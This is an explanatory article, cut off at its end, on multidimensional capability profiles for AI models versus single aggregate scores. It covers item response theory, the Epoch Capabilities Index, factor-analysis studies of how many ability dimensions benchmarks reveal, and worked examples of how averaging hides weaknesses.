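# Multidimensional capability profiles for AI models

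## What a capability profile is

A capability profile is a set of scores for one AI model, one for each domain, meaning an area of ability or knowledge such as logical reasoning or natural science. Researchers build a profile by giving the model many kinds of questions and tasks and scoring each kind separately, as a school marks a pupil in mathematics, French and history. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, and increasingly from images and sound, and which people use for many kinds of work. The main alternative to a profile is an aggregate score, a single number that combines results from many tests or domains. Announcements and league tables of new models usually lead with an aggregate score.

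For example, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) profiles Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro using nine short multiple-choice tests. Most of the tests are based on parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test.

| Test | What the model has to do | Questions | Correct | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Pick the right definition of a word | 184 | 99.5% | 96.7–100 |
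| Algebra in words | Work out from a description what balances a scale | 39 | 97.4% | 84.6–100 |
| Algebra in pictures | Do the same from an image | 39 | 97.4% | 87.1–100 |
| Matching digits | Find the exact copy of a string | 18 | 100% | 100–100 |
| Reversing digits | Find the string in reverse order | 18 | 100% | 100–100 |
| Sorting digits | Find the string in ascending order | 18 | 100% | 100–100 |
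| Sorting digits and letters | Find the string with both in order | 18 | 100% | 100–100 |
| Pattern completion | Choose the shape that continues a pattern | 45 | 80.0% | 66.6–88.8 |
| Anomaly detection | Spot what is missing from a picture | 49 | 79.6% | 65.3–89.8 |

A score in a capability profile is read much like a grade on a school report. A parent who reads "Mathematics: B" takes it as information about mathematics. The exam questions are a sample from a syllabus, and the parent trusts that a B pupil would do about as well on another sample. Strictly, "Pattern completion: 80%" means that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer to 36 of 45 visual puzzles, but most readers will want to conclude that the model is fairly good at finding the rule behind a set of shapes.

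That further step is riskier for the model than for the pupil, partly because the sample is small. With 45 puzzles, the model's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The perfect scores look more certain than they are because the researchers estimated the ranges by resampling the model's own answers, and resampling 18 right answers always gives 18 right answers. A model that gets 85% of such questions right in the long run would score 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty.

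A school report leaves out abilities that parents can take for granted. A pupil with a B in mathematics can also recognise a face and notice that a chair is missing a leg, so schools don't report on these things. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) observe in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that employers likewise test what separates one candidate from another, because they assume all adults share a foundation of perception, reasoning and communication. AI systems don't share that foundation, so a model's profile needs to include abilities that a school report would leave out. For example, spotting the missing part of a picture is one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's two weakest abilities.

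### Items, benchmarks and averages

An item is a single question or task in a test, such as one of the 45 puzzles. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that researchers use to test AI models. The nine tests above make up one benchmark of 428 items. A domain is any area that gets its own score. It can draw items from ten benchmarks, and a single benchmark can cover several domains. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues group their tests under verbal reasoning, working memory and visual reasoning, so the same answers could also produce a profile with three scores.

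The commonest aggregate score, according to *SkillEval* (2026), a proposal for profiling language models, is the plain average over items:

aggregate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of items and each S is the model's score on one item, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 406 of the 428 items correctly, or 94.9%. Averaging the nine test scores, so that each test counts equally, also gives 94.9%.

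The agreement is luck. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model that took the same nine tests, answered 284 items correctly, or 66%, but the average of its nine test scores is only 52%. The gap comes from vocabulary, which supplies 43% of the items. The model scored 96% on vocabulary but failed most of the visual puzzles. The two figures differ in whether they weight items or tests equally, so the choice between them depends on how much vocabulary ought to count. *SkillEval* makes a related objection, that the plain average depends on how hard the items happen to be and treats every item as equally good evidence about a single ability.

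### How schools, psychologists and employers report human ability

Schools give each pupil a profile of grades by subject, and many also compute an average. A pupil with an A in art and an F in mathematics can have the same average as a pupil with a C in everything. An admissions office ranking ten thousand applicants may accept that loss of detail, but an engineering department will check the mathematics grade.

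Whichever number a school reports, there are two standard ways to give it meaning. A norm-referenced score gives a test-taker's position relative to a group of test-takers. The publisher of the Wechsler test, for example, gave it to a large sample of people and set the scale so that the average index score is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave an adapted version to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, it scored 145 for verbal comprehension, which is three standard deviations above the human average (the 99.9th percentile), and 81 for perceptual reasoning, which is about one and a quarter below (the 10th percentile).

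Percentiles are often quoted partly because they are easy to grasp. Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in the 10th. But a percentile depends on the comparison group, and the same answers would rank lower if compared only with those of people who passed.

A criterion-referenced score instead states which described tasks a test-taker can do, whoever else took the test. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) uses both methods. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run PISA since 2000 to test 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Its scales are norm-referenced, because the OECD originally set each one so that students in its member countries averaged 500, with a standard deviation of 100. But the OECD also divides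 each scale into levels and describes what students at each level can do. A student at Level 2 in mathematics, for instance, can usually convert a price into another currency or compare the lengths of two routes, and this stays true even if students elsewhere improve. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that the organisation has since drawn on this experience to develop indicators that describe levels of AI capability in nine areas of human ability.

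The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) has tested pupils in their fourth and eighth years of school every four years since 1995. It follows what schools teach more closely than PISA does. Its scale is also centred on 500, with described benchmarks at 400, 475, 550 and 625. TIMSS reports an overall mathematics score as well as scores for narrower areas such as algebra and geometry. A domain can thus contain smaller domains, and test designers have to decide where to stop dividing.

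O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, describes hundreds of occupations by the tasks they involve and the skills and abilities they require. It rates how important each ability is to the occupation and what level the work requires. The result is a profile of the job, which an employer can compare with a profile of a worker. Prunty and colleagues think the O*NET skills list transfers badly to AI models, because it concentrates on professional attributes that distinguish one adult from another and leaves out basic capacities that a machine may lack.

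When AI researchers borrow a model of human cognitive abilities from psychology, they most readily choose the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges abilities in three layers. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and visual processing, as well as smell and touch. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues derived ten domains for AI from this hierarchy, leaving out the physical senses and motor skills, and weighted the domains equally in a total score.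 By their scoring, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

In all of these reports, the percentage of right answers depends on how hard the questions were. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict what will happen at a three-metre bar, but if we know only that the athlete cleared 85% of attempts, we can predict very little without the heights of the bars.

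Item response theory is a family of statistical models that put the athlete and the bar on the same scale. They predict success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The simplest member, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, has one ability, one difficulty and nothing else:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The term exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the chance is 1/2, or 50%. When ability is higher by 1, exp(−1) is 0.368 and the chance is 1/1.368, or 73%. When it is higher by 2, the chance is 1/1.135, or 88%. The curve is symmetrical, so a test-taker whose ability is 1 below the difficulty succeeds 27% of the time, and one whose ability is 2 below succeeds 12% of the time. Each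 extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e.

Suppose a model has an ability of 2. On three items with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives it chances of 88%, 73% and 50% of answering correctly, an average of 70%. On three items with difficulties of 2, 3 and 4, the same model averages 30%, even though its ability hasn't changed.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced ADeLe, a method that rates test items on 18 demand scales. A model's ability level is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. On items where knowledge of natural science was the dominant demand, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an average accuracy of 62% and an ability level of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower the average accuracy to below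 40% but leave the ability level at 4.3.

The simple formula has several limitations. It ignores lucky guesses, which on average get a fifth of the answers right on a test with five options. Its zero point is arbitrary, since adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves each prediction the same. Most importantly for profiles, it includes only one ability. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model averages 2.25 and the item averages 1.25, so a single scale built from those averages would favour success. Zhou and colleagues predict failure, because the item demands 4 of the second ability and the model has 2.

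### From single tasks to many subjects

For a long time, AI researchers had little use for capability profiles because each program did one task and got one score. They tested a photo-labelling program on labelling photographs and a translation program on translation. Language models changed this because a single model could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words.

Benchmarks also became broader. In 2018, GLUE combined nine language tasks and ranked systems by their average score. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks, later first author on *A Definition of AGI*, and several colleagues released Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), with roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In 2022, Stanford researchers released Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM). They tested 30 models across a range of uses and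 measured reliability, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy.

MMLU results could have been presented as a profile with a score for each of its 57 subjects, but in practice developers announced one percentage, the average across subjects. HELM published many separate measurements, but its leaderboard still ranked models by how often each beat the others.

A model can lead on an overall score and still trail on particular skills. In April 2026 the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the model's three-point lead on the company's overall index. Further down, the report ranked OpenAI first on five of the main tests and second to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on three. GPT-5.5 also set a record for accuracy on a knowledge test but trailed the best models on hallucination, the tendency to make up answers. Splitting a score into even a few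 subjects can reverse a ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's single capability scale. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

### Domains, units and the top of the scale

Anyone who draws up a capability profile must choose which domains to include, what units to score them in, and how to score models that exceed the human range. Researchers have made these choices very differently, sometimes for the same model.

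For example, Prunty and colleagues also profiled Gemini 3.1 Pro, but almost nothing in their profile corresponds to the table of nine tests. They started from 18 capacities that matter at work, dropped two because the AI models that rated the items disagreed about them, and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions. One of the eight is "action planning and simulation", which has no line in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on it, and the next best of six systems scored 2.37. Vocabulary has its own line in the table but isn't a separate dimension in their profile. One can't average the two profiles or check one against the other without first deciding which domains correspond.

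The units don't match either. A score of 4.25 is a position on a logarithmic scale of demand, similar in kind to ability in the formula above. A score of 80% is the share of right answers, and would fall if someone added harder puzzles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a third unit, the model's standing within a sample of people on each of ten faculties. Readers without statistical training will probably find this unit the easiest to use, but it requires recruiting and testing those people.

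Tests scored on a human scale can be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Three of the models that took the adapted Wechsler test scored the maximum of 150 for working memory, so the test could not rank them. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues responded by building harder tests, with strings of up to 1,600 digits or letters compared with the Wechsler test's eight or nine. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every one of those items right as well, and the researchers concede that their tests may already be too easy to measure further progress.

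Hendrycks and colleagues capped their scale because they wanted to define the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already gets full marks for mathematics, so a model that far surpassed it would get the same score. The DeepMind framework allows for a hypothetical system that beats everyone in the human sample on all ten faculties, but percentiles alone would not distinguish a system slightly better than the best person in the sample from one that was far better.

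## One score or several

Suppose an employer is choosing between two models with scores in four domains. Model A scores 90, 90, 90 and 30, and Model B scores 75 in all four. Both average 75, so an aggregate score ranks them equally. If the job needs at least 70 in every domain, only B can do it. If it needs 85 in the first domain and nothing from the fourth, only A can. The average doesn't help the employer choose for either job, and measuring it more precisely wouldn't change that.

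### Other ways to combine the scores

The simplest change to the plain average is to give the fourth domain more weight, but the ranking then depends on the weight chosen. If the fourth domain gets a share w of the total weight and the other three split the rest equally, A's aggregate is 90 − 60w, while B's stays at 75. A leads when w is below a quarter, and B leads when it is above.

Another option is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, which penalises uneven profiles. For A, it is the fourth root of 90 × 90 × 90 × 30, or 68.4. The minimum penalises them more because it keeps only the lowest score, which is 30 for A. The formulas disagree more widely for a third model, C.

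| Model | Scores | Average | Average with fourth domain counted twice | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 90, 30 | 75 | 66 | 68.4 | 30 |
| B | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 95, 95, 95, 55 | 85 | 79 | 82.9 | 55 |

C ranks first under every formula except the minimum, but it can't do the job that needs 70 in every domain. The minimum picks the right model for that job because the job requires the same score in each domain, but it picks the wrong one for a job that needs 90 in the first domain and 50 in the others, which C can do and B can't. The minimum is also easily distorted, since one unrepresentative set of questions in one domain can decide the whole score.

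An evaluator could instead publish the average with a second number showing how much the scores vary. The standard deviation is 26 for A's four scores and 0 for B's. A reader who sees an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 26 knows that A is weak somewhere, but not where. With all four scores, the employer can check any set of requirements, including ones the evaluator never thought of.

### What overall accuracy leaves out

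*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) gives real cases of the same problem. In one, a program classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but it misclassified women with darker skin about 35% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The 90% also depended on whose photographs were in the test. If the test had included only light-skinned faces, the same program's accuracy would have been higher.

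In another case, an AI system beat six radiologists overall at finding breast cancer in scans, yet it missed several cancers that all six found. The researchers who built it couldn't easily explain those errors. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists with the system, when the breakdown would give it a good reason to use both.

Among language-model benchmarks, the *Science* article criticizes BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Its leaderboard averaged scores across tasks, so a task about understanding sports counted as much as one about causal reasoning. Probably nobody had decided that the two were equally important. Equal weighting is the default in a plain average, and Burnell and colleagues complain that researchers seldom explain or even consider that choice.

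They recommend that researchers break results down by the features of a task that might affect performance, and design benchmarks so that those features vary systematically. They also want researchers to publish the result for every item, with a description of the item, so that others can make their own breakdowns. This was rare, and they cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences reported their results in full.

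Burnell applied the argument to GPT-4's 90th-percentile bar exam result in an interview for VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*. OpenAI hadn't said which questions the model got wrong. Burnell said a lawyer might not want to rely on it, whatever its percentile, if it failed on tasks that come up often in legal work.

The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 demand scales, adds that an average over an arbitrary mix of items is a fair guide to a model's performance only if the model is used on roughly the same mix, and that people give general-purpose models tasks that no benchmark designer anticipated. The demand scales are meant to predict performance on those tasks.

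Breakdowns have drawbacks too, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to label the items, and each slice's score is based on less data than the overall score. If an evaluator checks 20 slices with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, they should expect one false alarm on average even when the model is equally good at everything. A long profile can therefore contain apparent strengths and weaknesses that are due to chance.

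### The case for one score

Real scores mostly agree, unlike the four in the opening example, which were invented to disagree. If models that are good at mathematics are nearly always good at coding, law and biology too, a profile with ten scores may be little more than ten noisy copies of one score.

Epoch AI has calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics is almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

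A single score also has a practical advantage. Benchmarks don't stay useful for long, and evaluators rarely run old models on new tests or new models on old ones. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore requires a scale that spans both, and it's much easier to build one such scale than ten.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-developed attempt. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. It treats each benchmark much as item response theory treats a question:

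score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model's expected score, the share of the benchmark it should get right, follows the Rasch formula with a slope added. The expected score is still 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the slope determines how fast it rises with capability.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On ARC-AGI, the slope times the gap is 0.97, so the model's expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.97)), or 72%. The same calculation gives 59% on WeirdML. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better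 at separating models close to its own difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an old benchmark. A later model scored 88% on that benchmark and 27% on a harder one, and the newest model scored 50% on the harder one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the later model is 2 units above the old benchmark and 1 unit below the harder one. The harder benchmark is therefore 3 units above the old one, and the newest model is 3 units above the old model.

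With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues' published version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to tell from a score near either end of a benchmark's range how far the model is above or below that benchmark's level. The estimates don't use a model's release date, its developer or the computing power used to train it.

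Only differences between ECI values are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary, as it is in the Rasch formula. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It describes the resulting scale as linear, which is open to doubt for reasons related to the problem of measuring above the best humans.

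Ho and colleagues used the scale to study the pace of progress. In their original units, in which GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, the best available models improved by about 0.55 a year. Their central estimate was that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, but the plausible range ran from no fall to a 50-fold fall.

A third use is to detect sudden accelerations. In the historical data, the rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The detection method is still crude, and it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. Anthropic has nevertheless adopted a version of the index that includes internal benchmarks for its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

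With one number per model, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in models' results, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These same results helped to set the formula, so the figures somewhat overstate how well it predicts.

A harder test is to predict something outside the index. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, accounted for 97%, more than the index did, but with data on only about ten models. A score that combines many benchmarks can be more informative than most of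 the benchmarks in it.

### Where the single score misses

Some of the errors in the index's predictions are systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues took these differences as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had focused on different things.

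The index also depends on the mix of benchmarks it includes. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, the same questions would count about twice as much. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can inflate their models' scores by training towards particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI has since begun publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the first two keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index, but each model's capability is re-estimated using only the benchmarks in that domain. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The comparison is with other AI models, so the higher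 mathematics score doesn't mean that the model is better at mathematics than at other things by human standards.

Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on each domain scale, so the scales can't be used to compare how fast different domains have advanced. Even if mathematics had improved twice as fast as software engineering between those two models, both scales would show a rise of 20 points. The scales can still be used to identify a family of models that is unusually good at coding.

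Within those limits, there is a lasting pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Anthropic's models did better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their general scores predicted. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however, the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point. GPT-6 Astra's lead overall and Claude Fable 5.1's lead on software engineering fit this pattern.

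### How many dimensions researchers have found

If one number captures most of the differences between models and a second captures some of the rest, how many numbers are there in total? Researchers answer this with factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most, then the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. Each of these sums, called a component, accounts for a percentage of the total variance (variance is the square of the standard deviation).

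In a simple case, where every pair of k tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.5, which is roughly what psychologists find among people, the share is 54%. With a correlation of 0.73, it is 75%. The share also depends on the number of tests, so percentages from different studies aren't strictly comparable. At a correlation of 0.5, five tests give a share of 60% and forty give 51%. Factor analysis makes comparison harder still, because it models only the variance that the tests have in common.

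The first two large studies of language models found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed HELM results and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used results from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They expected a general factor with four narrower ones beneath it, as in human intelligence research, but found the general factor and only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

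Later studies report between one and eight dimensions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) both report a single dominant dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* adds a second, and Maimon, Cohen and colleagues' *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight.

| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions | Variance explained |
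|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 66% by the general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | ECI benchmarks from 2023 onwards | One large, one borderline | About half by the first |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight | About 85% together |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
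| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% |

The three-factor result has the weakest support of the early findings. It scored 0.70 on a standard index of how well a factor model fits the data, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, gave a similar grouping of tasks. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If that training caused both differences, a single score would have averaged the gain in reasoning with the loss in language modelling.

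Epoch AI's second component gives positive weight to benchmarks in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, and negative weight to vision and hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as Claude, and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, which is how the component got its name. The component was only borderline statistically significant.

The findings of eight factors and of one dominant factor conflict less than they seem to, because different sets of factors can predict the same correlations. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.64. They might depend on two unrelated skills, with loadings (the strength of the dependence) of 0.8 and 0.4 for the first test and 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The predicted correlation is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. Alternatively, both tests might have a loading of 0.85 on one general ability, while a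 minor second factor helps on one test and hurts on the other, with loadings of 0.28 and −0.28. The predicted correlation is then 0.85² − 0.28² ≈ 0.64.

Both explanations fit the data equally well. In the first, each skill explains 40% of the variance. In the second, the general ability explains 72% and the minor factor 8%. Statisticians call the move from one to the other a rotation, and they choose between rotations mainly for ease of interpretation. Maimon and colleagues assume that skills are uncorrelated, and their method favours solutions in which each test depends heavily on only a few skills. That would tend to spread a general ability across the eight skills.

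Their factors are nonetheless fairly stable. When they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors were still recognisable. The factors can also distinguish models with similar overall ratings. Two models had almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but quite different scores on the eight factors. The factors don't always follow familiar subjects. One combines mathematics problems with faithful summaries of long stories, perhaps because both require exactness.

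*JE-IRT* (2025) fitted a statistical model to 112 language models' answers to individual questions, rather than to their scores on whole benchmarks. The differences between models were spread over many dimensions. But the effective number of dimensions kept rising as the researchers allowed more, so the result is better evidence against a single score than for any particular number of dimensions.

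### Why do the scores rise together?

Epoch AI's analysis offers two possible explanations for the dominant dimension. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs success on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve every ability.

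The correlations look much the same in either world, so more factor analysis of existing benchmarks is unlikely to settle the question. The answer matters, though, to anyone who wants to rely on one score. In the deep world, a high ECI is a reason to expect good results even on an unfamiliar kind of task, but in the contingent world, only on the kinds that developers have worked on. Epoch AI takes Claude's pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what developers have trained the models on.

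Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Large models beat small ones at almost everything, so a sample that mixes the two will produce a strong general factor regardless of how the abilities are structured. When Kearns included size in the statistical model as a direct influence on the abilities, the dominant factor disappeared and the model fitted the data better.

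Model size only partly explains the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between the general factor and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) was 0.54. Squaring this gives 0.29, so a straight-line relation with size accounts for less than a third of the variation in the general factor. The true relation is curved, so the actual share would be somewhat higher. Training methods, data and release date could explain some of the rest, and each could raise many scores at once without a single underlying ability.

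### The count depends on who takes which tests

Mixing old and new models has the same effect as mixing small and large ones. For example, three older models might score (10, 15), (35, 30) and (60, 55) in mathematics and vision, and three new ones (82, 88), (85, 83) and (88, 78). Across all six, the correlation between the two subjects is 0.98, so one number per model would summarise both scores very well. Among the three new models, the correlation is −1, because those better at mathematics are worse at vision. A historian of AI could use the single number, but a buyer, who is presumably choosing among the new models, would need both scores.

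Epoch AI gives the range of models tested as a reason for caution about its own correlations between benchmarks. METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a range narrow enough that benchmarks could rank them differently.

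Krakauer looked for the same effect by dividing models into periods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among the eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among the four released from September 2024 onward, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a change. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance, and usually much more.

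The same paper proposes some summary measures of generality for a group of models. One is the first component's share of the variance. Another is its size relative to the second component. A third, the effective number of dimensions, uses all the components at once:

effective dimensions = (sum of component variances)² / (sum of squared component variances)

If all the variance lies in one component, the number of effective dimensions is 1, and if five components share it equally, the number is 5. For Krakauer's main set of five benchmarks, the component variances are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, which gives about 1.2 effective dimensions. These measures describe how a group of models differ from one another, not whether any one model is good at everything. A group of weak models could also have 1.2 effective dimensions if the better ones were better at everything.

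A more basic problem is that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all the models share or all of them lack, because factors come from correlations, and correlations depend on differences between models. If every model scores 100% on a spelling test, or zero on a test of tying knots, the standard deviation is zero and the test's correlation with any other test is undefined. Krakauer makes this point about saturated benchmarks, which drop out of the analysis once models have mastered them. Factor analysis also misses abilities that nobody tests. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covered spatial ability, and they suggest that this may have inflated their general factor.

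Factor analysis helps someone designing a profile find scores that separate the available models, but it can't show which abilities a job requires. If every model on the market is equally bad at judging whether a box will fit on a shelf, a score for that ability won't help rank them, but a warehouse that needs the ability still has to know that the models are bad at it.

Adding people to the analysis brings some of the missing dimensions back. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale can produce both orders. A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore includes nine levels of human test-taker, from an average person to a committee of experts, and gives each test-taker four abilities in place of one:

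score = g + (1 − g) × logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − difficulty)

Here g is the score guessing would produce, each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, and each a is that ability's weight in the benchmark. The logistic function is the same S-shaped curve as before, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The four abilities come out of the data unnamed, so the researchers named them after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks carried out step by step), and legacy question answering (older, mostly saturated benchmarks).

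The best models scored above every human level in science. In fluid intelligence, they were probably above the average person but below the experts. The fourth ability mostly reflects missing data, since nobody had run its old benchmarks on the latest models. Even so, the four-ability version was far better than a single-ability version at predicting scores left out of the fitting.

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis using the data alone produced different sets of abilities. The runs converged on one set of four only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as non-experts at everything and nudged each new model's estimates above its predecessor's. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human levels differently. With three abilities instead of four, the runs again produced different results. The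 number four therefore depends partly on those assumptions and on the choice of benchmarks, and it would be a mistake to read it as the true number of abilities.

The formula also adds the abilities together, so a great strength can make up for a serious weakness. Model A, with three scores of 90, could pass a test that depends partly on the fourth domain, where it is weak. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once, but they couldn't get it to converge.

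### When a separate score is worth reporting

Exam boards have long faced a narrower version of this question. They already have a total score, but teachers and pupils also ask for subscores, which cover parts of the test, such as algebra within mathematics. In 2008 the American statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a way to decide whether a subscore is worth reporting.

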